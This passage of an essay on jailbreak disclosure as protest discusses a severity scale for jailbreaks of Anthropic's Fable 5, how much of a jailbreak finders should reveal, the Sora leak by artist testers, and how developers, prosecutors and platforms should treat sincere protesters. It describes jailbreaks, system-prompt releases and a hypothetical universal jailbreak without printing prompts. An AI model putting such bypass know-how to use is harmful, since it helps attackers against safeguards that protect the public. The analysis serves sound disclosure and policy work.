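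Assessors add the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. They can raise that level, for example if the jailbreak reveals a serious new flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is 0, they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

Suppose the engineer's jailbreak lets Fable 5 find certain flaws in web applications somewhat better than other public models. An assessor might give it 2 for capability gain and 1 each for breadth and ease of weaponization. In the table below, D stands for the full discoverability score. The last column shows what happens if other public models turn out to find these flaws equally well.

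| | Reported and kept confidential | Posted publicly | Posted publicly, no capability gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Breadth | 1 | 1 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | 1 | 1 | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | D | Not scored |
| Raw sum | 4 | 4 + D | CJS-0 |

Publication adds only D to a jailbreak's raw total. Whether the increase moves the jailbreak up a level depends on how close the private total was to the next threshold. But publicity does not raise the calculated level of a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports examples from Anthropic that follow this pattern. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while a database attack from common tutorials is CJS-0.

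The capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else would have helped attackers a great deal, but finding it today gives them nothing because every scanner already detects it. A protester who waits may therefore be able to publish the same results at a much lower severity level. The technique itself may remain harmful, though, because it could also work on a newer and more capable model.

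Pliny's June announcement would probably rate CJS-0 for its cybersecurity content if Anthropic described his outputs correctly. His release of what he said was the system prompt is outside the scale. Anthropic doesn't regard such a release as a cybersecurity risk and says it publishes its system prompts itself.

Amazon's finding would probably also start at CJS-0, because weaker models reproduced the results. Stopping at zero is a problem if the testers tried only easy tasks, because the calculation ends before anyone considers how broadly the technique works. Anthropic drafted the scale while it was arguing that Amazon's finding was minor, and the scale supports that conclusion. Assessors can raise the level if they think the calculation understates the danger, but they would first have to test harder tasks.

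The discoverability score is also unclear for a finding like Amazon's. Anthropic gives the full score to a technique "so easy to find that it might as well be public", and 0 to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. A technique that is just an ordinary request, reported confidentially, fits both descriptions. The full score makes more sense, because confidentiality gives little protection if another user may type the same request by accident. Anthropic also doesn't define "trusted reporter", so a pseudonymous jailbreaker who keeps a method secret might not get the 0 that Amazon would.

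The scale does not measure motive or public benefit. The engineer's prompt gets the same score whether she posts it to expose a bad policy or someone else posts it to help burglars. That is reasonable when a security team has to decide what to fix first. But neither the scale nor CNAS's four axes credit a jailbreak for proving a company's safety claims false.

Other developers may adopt something similar. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had proposed a rating system for jailbreaks like CVSS, the usual severity score for software flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that one developer may treat a jailbreak as extremely serious while another barely reacts. A common standard could help protesters too, because it would make it harder for a company to play down an embarrassing jailbreak.

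### How much to disclose

A finder can publish a good deal without publishing the prompt. Each row of this table adds something to the ones above it.

| What the finder reveals | What the public learns | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| That a jailbreak exists | The safeguards have failed at least once, if the claim is true | A reason to start looking |
| Which models it affects | Which companies need to answer for it | A choice of targets |
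| Its general type | What kind of weakness the models have | A narrower search |
| The technique | How the failure happens, in enough detail for experts to check | A method that skilled people can rebuild |
| The working prompt | Proof that anyone can check | A method that anyone can use |

Disclosures in the upper rows can still be strongly critical. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, the safety nonprofit that Gleave leads, estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found that breaking the safeguards of either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro would have cost less than $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. A customer or legislator can act on that result without knowing any of the prompts. The result is also more credible than an unsupported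 boast because FAR.AI tested all four models under identical conditions.

The engineer needs to disclose even less, because she is complaining that the filter blocks too much. A list of harmless requests it refused would support her case better than proof that she can bypass it. A protester who thinks the safeguards are too weak has more reason to show a failure, but can make most of that argument by reporting that the jailbreak exists and naming the models.

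The working prompt matters most to people who couldn't have found it themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. Such a group may have little talent for inventing jailbreaks but could still copy a published one.

Publishing the technique mainly helps skilled attackers, and the technique can remain useful for a long time. The 11 jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 on its first day were already in 0DIN's catalogue, so they needed no new research. After a company fixes the model that a protester attacked, the technique may still work on future models.

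CNAS treats publishing a technique and publishing a prompt as different degrees of diffusion, whereas Anthropic gives any public technique the full discoverability score. CNAS's distinction is useful as long as turning a description into a working prompt takes expertise. It will matter less as AI systems get better at this, and judging by Anthropic's automated system, they already seem to be good at finding jailbreaks. Leaving out the prompt may therefore not make a detailed description safe to publish.

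### Does publication speed up fixes?

Supporters of fuller disclosure argue that companies act faster under public pressure. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang found evidence of this in ordinary software, where vendors released patches sooner once a flaw was public (*An empirical analysis of software vendors' patch release behavior*, 2010). But attackers read the same announcements, so a faster patch doesn't necessarily mean less harm.

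The result may not carry over to jailbreaks. Users often have to install software patches themselves, and attackers can keep exploiting the flaw on unpatched machines. A hosted model has no such delay, so publishing a jailbreak may be less dangerous in this respect than publishing a software flaw, provided the developer responds quickly and the fix works.

However, a developer in a hurry may block only the published wording of a jailbreak, in which case response times would make publication look more effective than it was. A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, so a protester who wants to pressure one developer can expose the customers of others she never contacted.

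Better evidence would come from comparing jailbreaks disclosed in different levels of detail, recording how long each took to fix and how often people tried to use it before the fix. Developers have most of that information in their logs. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would publish how long fixes took for each model, but measuring attempted misuse would still require the developers' help.

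A quick fix could even work against a protester like the engineer. If she posted her prompt to get the filter narrowed, Anthropic might widen it within days, because the easiest way to stop a new jailbreak is often to make the filter more cautious. Anthropic's fix for the technique in Amazon's report also blocked more harmless requests.

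## Whether a protest motive should change the response

A severity score doesn't account for the engineer's reasons, but someone still has to decide whether to close her account, take down her post or charge her with a crime. OpenAI faced a milder version of this problem in November 2024, when artists testing its unreleased video generator, Sora, opened it to the public. They already had access, so they didn't need a jailbreak. They also published an open letter, which made their political purpose unusually clear.

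### The Sora leak

On 26 November the artists put up a page that let anyone make Sora videos of up to ten seconds on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. In *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues complained that hundreds of artists were doing unpaid testing for a company worth $150 billion. They said a competition would get a few of them a screening and minimal compensation, and nobody could share a video until OpenAI approved it. They accused OpenAI of "art washing", meaning that it was using them to advertise Sora as a useful tool for artists. They wanted fair pay, more openness from OpenAI, and support for the arts beyond publicity, but they did not object to AI art itself.

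Seventeen artists and groups signed by name, alongside anonymous testers. About 300 people had access to Sora, and C21Media could not say how many of them supported the leak.

OpenAI ended the leak after about three hours by suspending every early user. Visitors had made 217 videos by then, according to Elwes (2024) in *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction*. In *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, Goldman (2024) quoted a spokesperson saying that participation was voluntary and that OpenAI would keep supporting artists through grants and events. That answers part of the complaint about unpaid work but not the one about approving videos.

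The artists broke a rule, though perhaps not a law. According to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), OpenAI required testers to use Sora responsibly and keep confidential details private. Giving strangers access presumably breached at least the first requirement. A hacking charge is also easier to imagine here than for an ordinary jailbreak, because the public used access that OpenAI had given only to testers. The disobedience was mostly indirect, since the artists were protesting about pay and publicity rather than about who could use Sora.

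The artists' complaint was specific, and many of them publicly supported it. But an anonymous hacktivist helped Elwes organise the protest, and a signature on the letter doesn't show who supplied the login details. Elwes says the artists knowingly gave up their access and any part in OpenAI's future programmes, but that was a modest sacrifice for people already unhappy with the arrangement.

The leak did little harm to outsiders. Goldman points out that leaking the model's weights would have been much worse, because OpenAI could switch off access but could not recall leaked weights. Testers who had never agreed to the protest lost more, because the suspension covered them too.

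The artists' case is weakest on the use of ordinary channels. They mention no earlier complaint to OpenAI in their letter, and they could have resigned together and published the same text, though fewer reporters would have noticed. Leaving a voluntary testing programme is much easier than leaving a job in Walzer's car factory.

The leak still comes closer to civil disobedience than Pliny's June post does, because it was a collective act with a clear demand. The artists could also appeal to a principle OpenAI had professed. Marc Rotenberg, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told Goldman that the leak was "deeply ironic" because OpenAI had started as a company whose research was open to all.

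### Two equally sincere protesters

The Sora leak was fairly harmless, so it doesn't show how to respond when a sincere protester creates a serious danger. Two hypothetical posts make the problem clearer.

A hospital pharmacist finds that an AI model refuses ordinary questions about treating poisoning. She jailbreaks it and checks the answers against a standard textbook. She posts the refused questions and the harmless answers under her own name and asks the developer to allow such questions. She sends the jailbreak prompt only to the developer.

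A programmer, also under his own name, posts a manifesto that calls all AI safeguards censorship, along with a working universal jailbreak. The jailbreak gives people with little training far more help in attacking hospitals and power stations than any other available tool. He doesn't warn the developer. He is as sincere as the pharmacist and would go to jail for his beliefs.

Whoever responds to these posts could adopt one of four policies:

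- Ignore the protesters' motives and judge only what they did and how dangerous it was.
- Treat conscientious protesters more leniently than other people who do the same thing.
- Refuse any leniency, because people who publish jailbreaks put third parties at risk without their consent.
- Reduce the need for protest by letting people contest the restrictions themselves.

### Judging only conduct and risk

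A developer who ignores motives will still treat these two people very differently. The pharmacist has at most broken the terms of service, while the programmer has given strangers a dangerous tool.

The legal philosopher Kent Greenawalt gives another reason to treat protesters like everyone else, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Even if officials excuse only justified acts, other people may misunderstand the exception, and the law may then deter similar but unjustified acts less effectively. If a developer forgave the programmer because of his manifesto, the next person to release a dangerous prompt would probably write a manifesto too.

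A policy can ignore a person's motive and still consider their intent. Someone who posts a prompt so that a reader will attack a hospital wants the attack to happen. The programmer doesn't, however reckless he is, and a sensible policy would take that difference into account. It would also consider precautions, such as the pharmacist's decision to keep the prompt out of her post.

The main weakness of this policy is that it leaves the complaint unanswered. The developer could follow the policy and still close the pharmacist's account, block her jailbreak and keep refusing questions about poisoning.

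### Leniency for acts of conscience

The best-known argument for leniency concerns men who disobeyed US draft laws out of conscience during the Vietnam War. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made it in 1968, and the New York Review of Books reprinted the opening in *Ronald Dworkin (1931–2013)* (2013). In it, he accepts that society "cannot endure" if it tolerates all disobedience, but sees no evidence that it will collapse if it tolerates some.

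In *On Not Prosecuting Civil Disobedience*, a later reprint of the same essay, Dworkin (1989) points out that American prosecutors already choose which cases to bring. He argues that people who disobey out of conscience have better motives than people who commit crimes out of greed, and that a society that punishes people for acting on conscience loses some of its most loyal citizens. He also finds it hard to call people unfair for following their own judgment about the draft law, since it was unclear whether the law was valid.

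The argument about doubtful law applies well to jailbreaks, because it is far from clear that an ordinary jailbreak breaks any American law. But Dworkin wanted the state to protect protesters only when it could do so "without great damage to other policies", and keeping attackers out of hospitals is clearly such a policy. He also thought civil disobedience should appeal to fundamental principles rather than judgments about policy, and he considered protests against nuclear weapons unjustified for that reason. A dispute over how cautious an AI filter should be looks like one about policy. The political philosopher Robert Goodin called Dworkin's distinction arbitrary, and the pharmacist's case shows why, since she could just as easily say her complaint is about patients' right to care.

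Kimberley Brownlee, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, would let protesters use their convictions as a defence in court. She calls this a "demands-of-conviction" defence in *Expert Report* (Brownlee, 2023), which she wrote for the trials of two climate activists. The defence is an excuse, so defendants would have to prove only that they acted on a deep and sincere belief, not that they acted rightly. Brownlee thinks a law that always demands obedience over people's deepest commitments fails to respect their autonomy. Such a law may also weaken their capacity for judgment, and with it their willingness to obey good laws.

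Brownlee adapted this excuse from Jeremy Horder, a former UK Law Commissioner, who would offer it to some conscientious objectors but not to civil disobedients. She thinks civil disobedients deserve it more, because they act openly and accept the risks.

The programmer is sincere, so this excuse might reduce his blame, but it would not justify his protest. For Brownlee, a justified protest must have a just cause, be a last resort and show "parsimony", which limits the kind of breach a protester may commit. Like Rawls, who used a treason statute as his example, she thinks people should protest against some rules only by breaking others. Someone who objects to a safeguard against attacks on hospitals therefore has to protest in a way that doesn't help people attack hospitals.

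Brownlee doesn't require protesters to give the authorities advance notice, but she thinks people who block a road should warn the emergency services if the blockade might get in their way. An AI developer is in the position of both the authorities and the emergency services, because the patch that ends the protest also protects the public. If the programmer keeps his protest secret from the developer, he therefore also fails to warn the only people who could prevent the harm.

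### Defensible without being civil

Dworkin's and Brownlee's arguments work best for people who protest openly, and are harder to apply to Pliny or to the hacktivist who helped with the Sora leak. The political theorist William Scheuerman's view fits such people better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among the writers who think a person can remain faithful to the law while disobeying it covertly or evading punishment. But part of his case rests on the harsh penalties that some protesters face, and that part does little to support most jailbreakers, who are likely to lose only an account.

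Lai goes further in *Justifying Uncivil Disobedience*, arguing that if a common defense of civil disobedience succeeds, it must also justify some uncivil disobedience, including some hacktivism. Many philosophers say that we should obey the law because doing so serves values such as justice or fair democratic decisions, and that we may break it when disobedience serves those values better. Lai replies that covert or even violent acts will sometimes serve them best. Uncivil acts are also not always more harmful than civil ones. A leak may only embarrass a government, while protesters who openly occupy an airport runway can disrupt flights around the world.

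This is persuasive as a defence of secrecy. Someone who uses a pseudonym to show that a company has exaggerated its safeguards may do a lot of good without being civil. But Lai still requires an act to be necessary and proportionate, and he gives less weight to harm to the people responsible for an injustice than to harm to everyone else. The Sora leak mainly burdened OpenAI, though the other testers suffered too. The programmer's post could injure patients anywhere, so it fails Lai's test even though he doesn't require protesters to be civil.

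### Faked motives and publicity

Leniency toward protesters is easy to exploit, because anyone can attach a manifesto to a jailbreak. Lai (2021), in *Civil Disobedience, Costly Signals, and Leveraging Injustice*, argues that civil disobedience persuades people because it requires sacrifice. Like Himma, he treats a willingness to go to jail as evidence of sincerity. Lai thinks it is unjust to punish a justified protest, but sparing the protesters weakens their message. Fines are a poor substitute for jail, because supporters can pay them and a rich sponsor could hire people to protest.

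Most jailbreakers have proved little by this standard. A closed account is a small loss to someone who can open another, and a well-known jailbreaker may gain followers from a ban.

Brownlee has two replies to the worry that people will falsely claim a protest motive: courts face the same problem wherever defendants can plead necessity, and sincere protesters should not have to answer for other people's behaviour. She is right about courts, but they can question a defendant and examine evidence over several days, which a company's enforcement team can't do for every account it reviews.

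The developer's team could judge people who disclose jailbreaks by their precautions instead of their beliefs. If people withhold the prompt, warn the developer and name the rule they want changed, their posts are safer whatever they believe. Someone who takes these steps only to get leniency has still done what a sincere protester ought to do, so the developer loses nothing by treating the two alike.

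Leniency may also reward publicity. A company might forgive a jailbreaker with a large following to avoid bad press, and ban an unknown one for the same act. Greenawalt saw a reason to treat open defiance more harshly, because officials who ignore it may lose respect and encourage imitators. Neither approach is fair to someone who has published only harmless answers, since a larger audience doesn't make those answers more dangerous. Audience size matters a great deal if the post contains a working prompt, because every reader can then use it.

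### When strangers bear the risk

The argument for refusing leniency is strongest in the programmer's case, because nobody asked the patients whether they would accept a higher risk of an attack on their hospital so that he could express his views on censorship. Himma would condemn the post for much the same reason.

But a lack of consent isn't enough to condemn an act. Drivers put strangers at risk without asking them, and so do AI developers when they release models whose safeguards they know are imperfect. The programmer's act is objectionable because he made a severe harm much more likely, when he could have argued against the safeguards without creating that risk.

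None of this applies to the pharmacist, who put nobody at serious risk. A developer might object that every successful jailbreak encourages others to try, but a newspaper article about the jailbreak would do the same. A policy of no leniency therefore makes sense only above some level of danger, which a severity scale could help to set.

Banning or suing finders for publishing even harmless demonstrations could also lead them to keep quiet and leave the flaws open, or to sell their methods privately, which attracts less attention than a public protest. Microsoft's allegations against Storm-2139 suggest that some people will pay for access to a model without working safeguards.

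Any estimate of how many finders would react this way is a guess, and some would sell whatever the rules were. The danger is smaller if the severe penalties apply only to selling a dangerous method or releasing it to the public. A finder could then report a jailbreak, announce that it exists and criticise the company at little risk, as a good safe harbour would also allow.

### A way to contest the restrictions

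The pharmacist would not have needed a jailbreak if the developer had given her a fair way to challenge its model's refusals. Forms for reporting flaws would help her no more than they would help the network engineer.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Lefkowitz argues that the losing side in a democratic decision keeps a right to dispute it, including through suitably restrained civil disobedience. His reason is that a democracy has to end debate at some point in order to act, but the losing side might have won with more time or money. Users of an AI model have an even better claim to be heard, since they never had a vote on its restrictions.

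A developer could let users appeal a refusal by explaining why the request was harmless. Someone outside the team that built the filter would have to reply within a fixed time and give reasons. The developer would publish how many appeals it received and how many succeeded. For disputes about a whole subject, such as poisons, an independent panel could hear from users and from people whom a looser rule might endanger. Attackers would use appeals to try to learn where the filter is weak, so the reasons would sometimes have to be vague.

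The pharmacist would probably win. If she went straight to a jailbreak without trying the process, she would find it harder to claim that she had no alternative. But skipping a process that never changes anything should not count against her, because otherwise a company could keep its critics busy forever. The published success rate would help outsiders judge whether the process changes anything.

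The programmer wants no safeguards at all, so he would lose a challenge to the rules, and he might then publish his jailbreak anyway. Giving people a way to contest the rules therefore reduces the number of protests but doesn't settle how to respond to the most dangerous ones.

OpenAI could have offered the artists testing Sora something similar for their complaints about pay and approval. If it had refused to negotiate, the artists would have had a better reason for the leak.

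### What a developer, a prosecutor and a platform should do

A protest motive affects how much blame people deserve for publishing a jailbreak, but it doesn't make the jailbreak any less dangerous. The motive should matter most to a prosecutor, because punishment expresses blame. It should matter much less to a developer fixing a model or a platform removing a prompt, since both are mainly trying to prevent harm.

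The developer should first find out what each jailbreak unlocks. It should leave the pharmacist's account open, fix the weakness she reported, and either allow her questions or explain publicly why it won't. Fixing the weakness but ignoring her complaint would be a mistake, because it would tend to trivialise her protest. Lai observes that officials sometimes refuse to arrest protesters to achieve the same effect.

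In the programmer's case, the developer should block the jailbreak, suspend his account and warn other companies whose models may be vulnerable. It can do all this without deciding whether he is sincere. It should still let him appeal to someone outside the company, because a developer that punishes its own critics has a conflict of interest.

The prosecutor should leave the pharmacist alone, since she has probably committed no crime. The programmer's case is harder because his post is dangerous but may not break an existing law, especially if he used his own account and did not want to help an attacker. A prosecutor should not stretch a hacking statute to cover him. If legislators want to ban the release of such prompts, they should specify in the law how dangerous a prompt must be and what its publisher must have known.

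If the programmer breaks a law, he should be able to explain his motive in court. That motive may justify a less serious charge or a somewhat shorter sentence than someone would get for publishing the same prompt out of malice. But he should not receive the verdict that the legal scholar Matthew Hall proposed, "guilty but civilly disobedient". As Lai describes it, that verdict is for people who act openly and respectfully and cause as little disruption as possible.

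The platform should leave the pharmacist's post up even if it embarrasses the developer. It should remove the programmer's prompt quickly, because people will copy it, but leave his manifesto up. Platform staff usually can't judge how dangerous a jailbreak is, so they will need the developer's help, but the developer may exaggerate the danger to get rid of criticism. The platform should therefore require a specific explanation from the developer, tell the author what it removed and why, and have an independent expert review the decision soon afterwards.

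The Sora leak ended in roughly this way, although OpenAI rather than Hugging Face cut off access. After three hours, visitors could no longer make videos but could still read the artists' letter.
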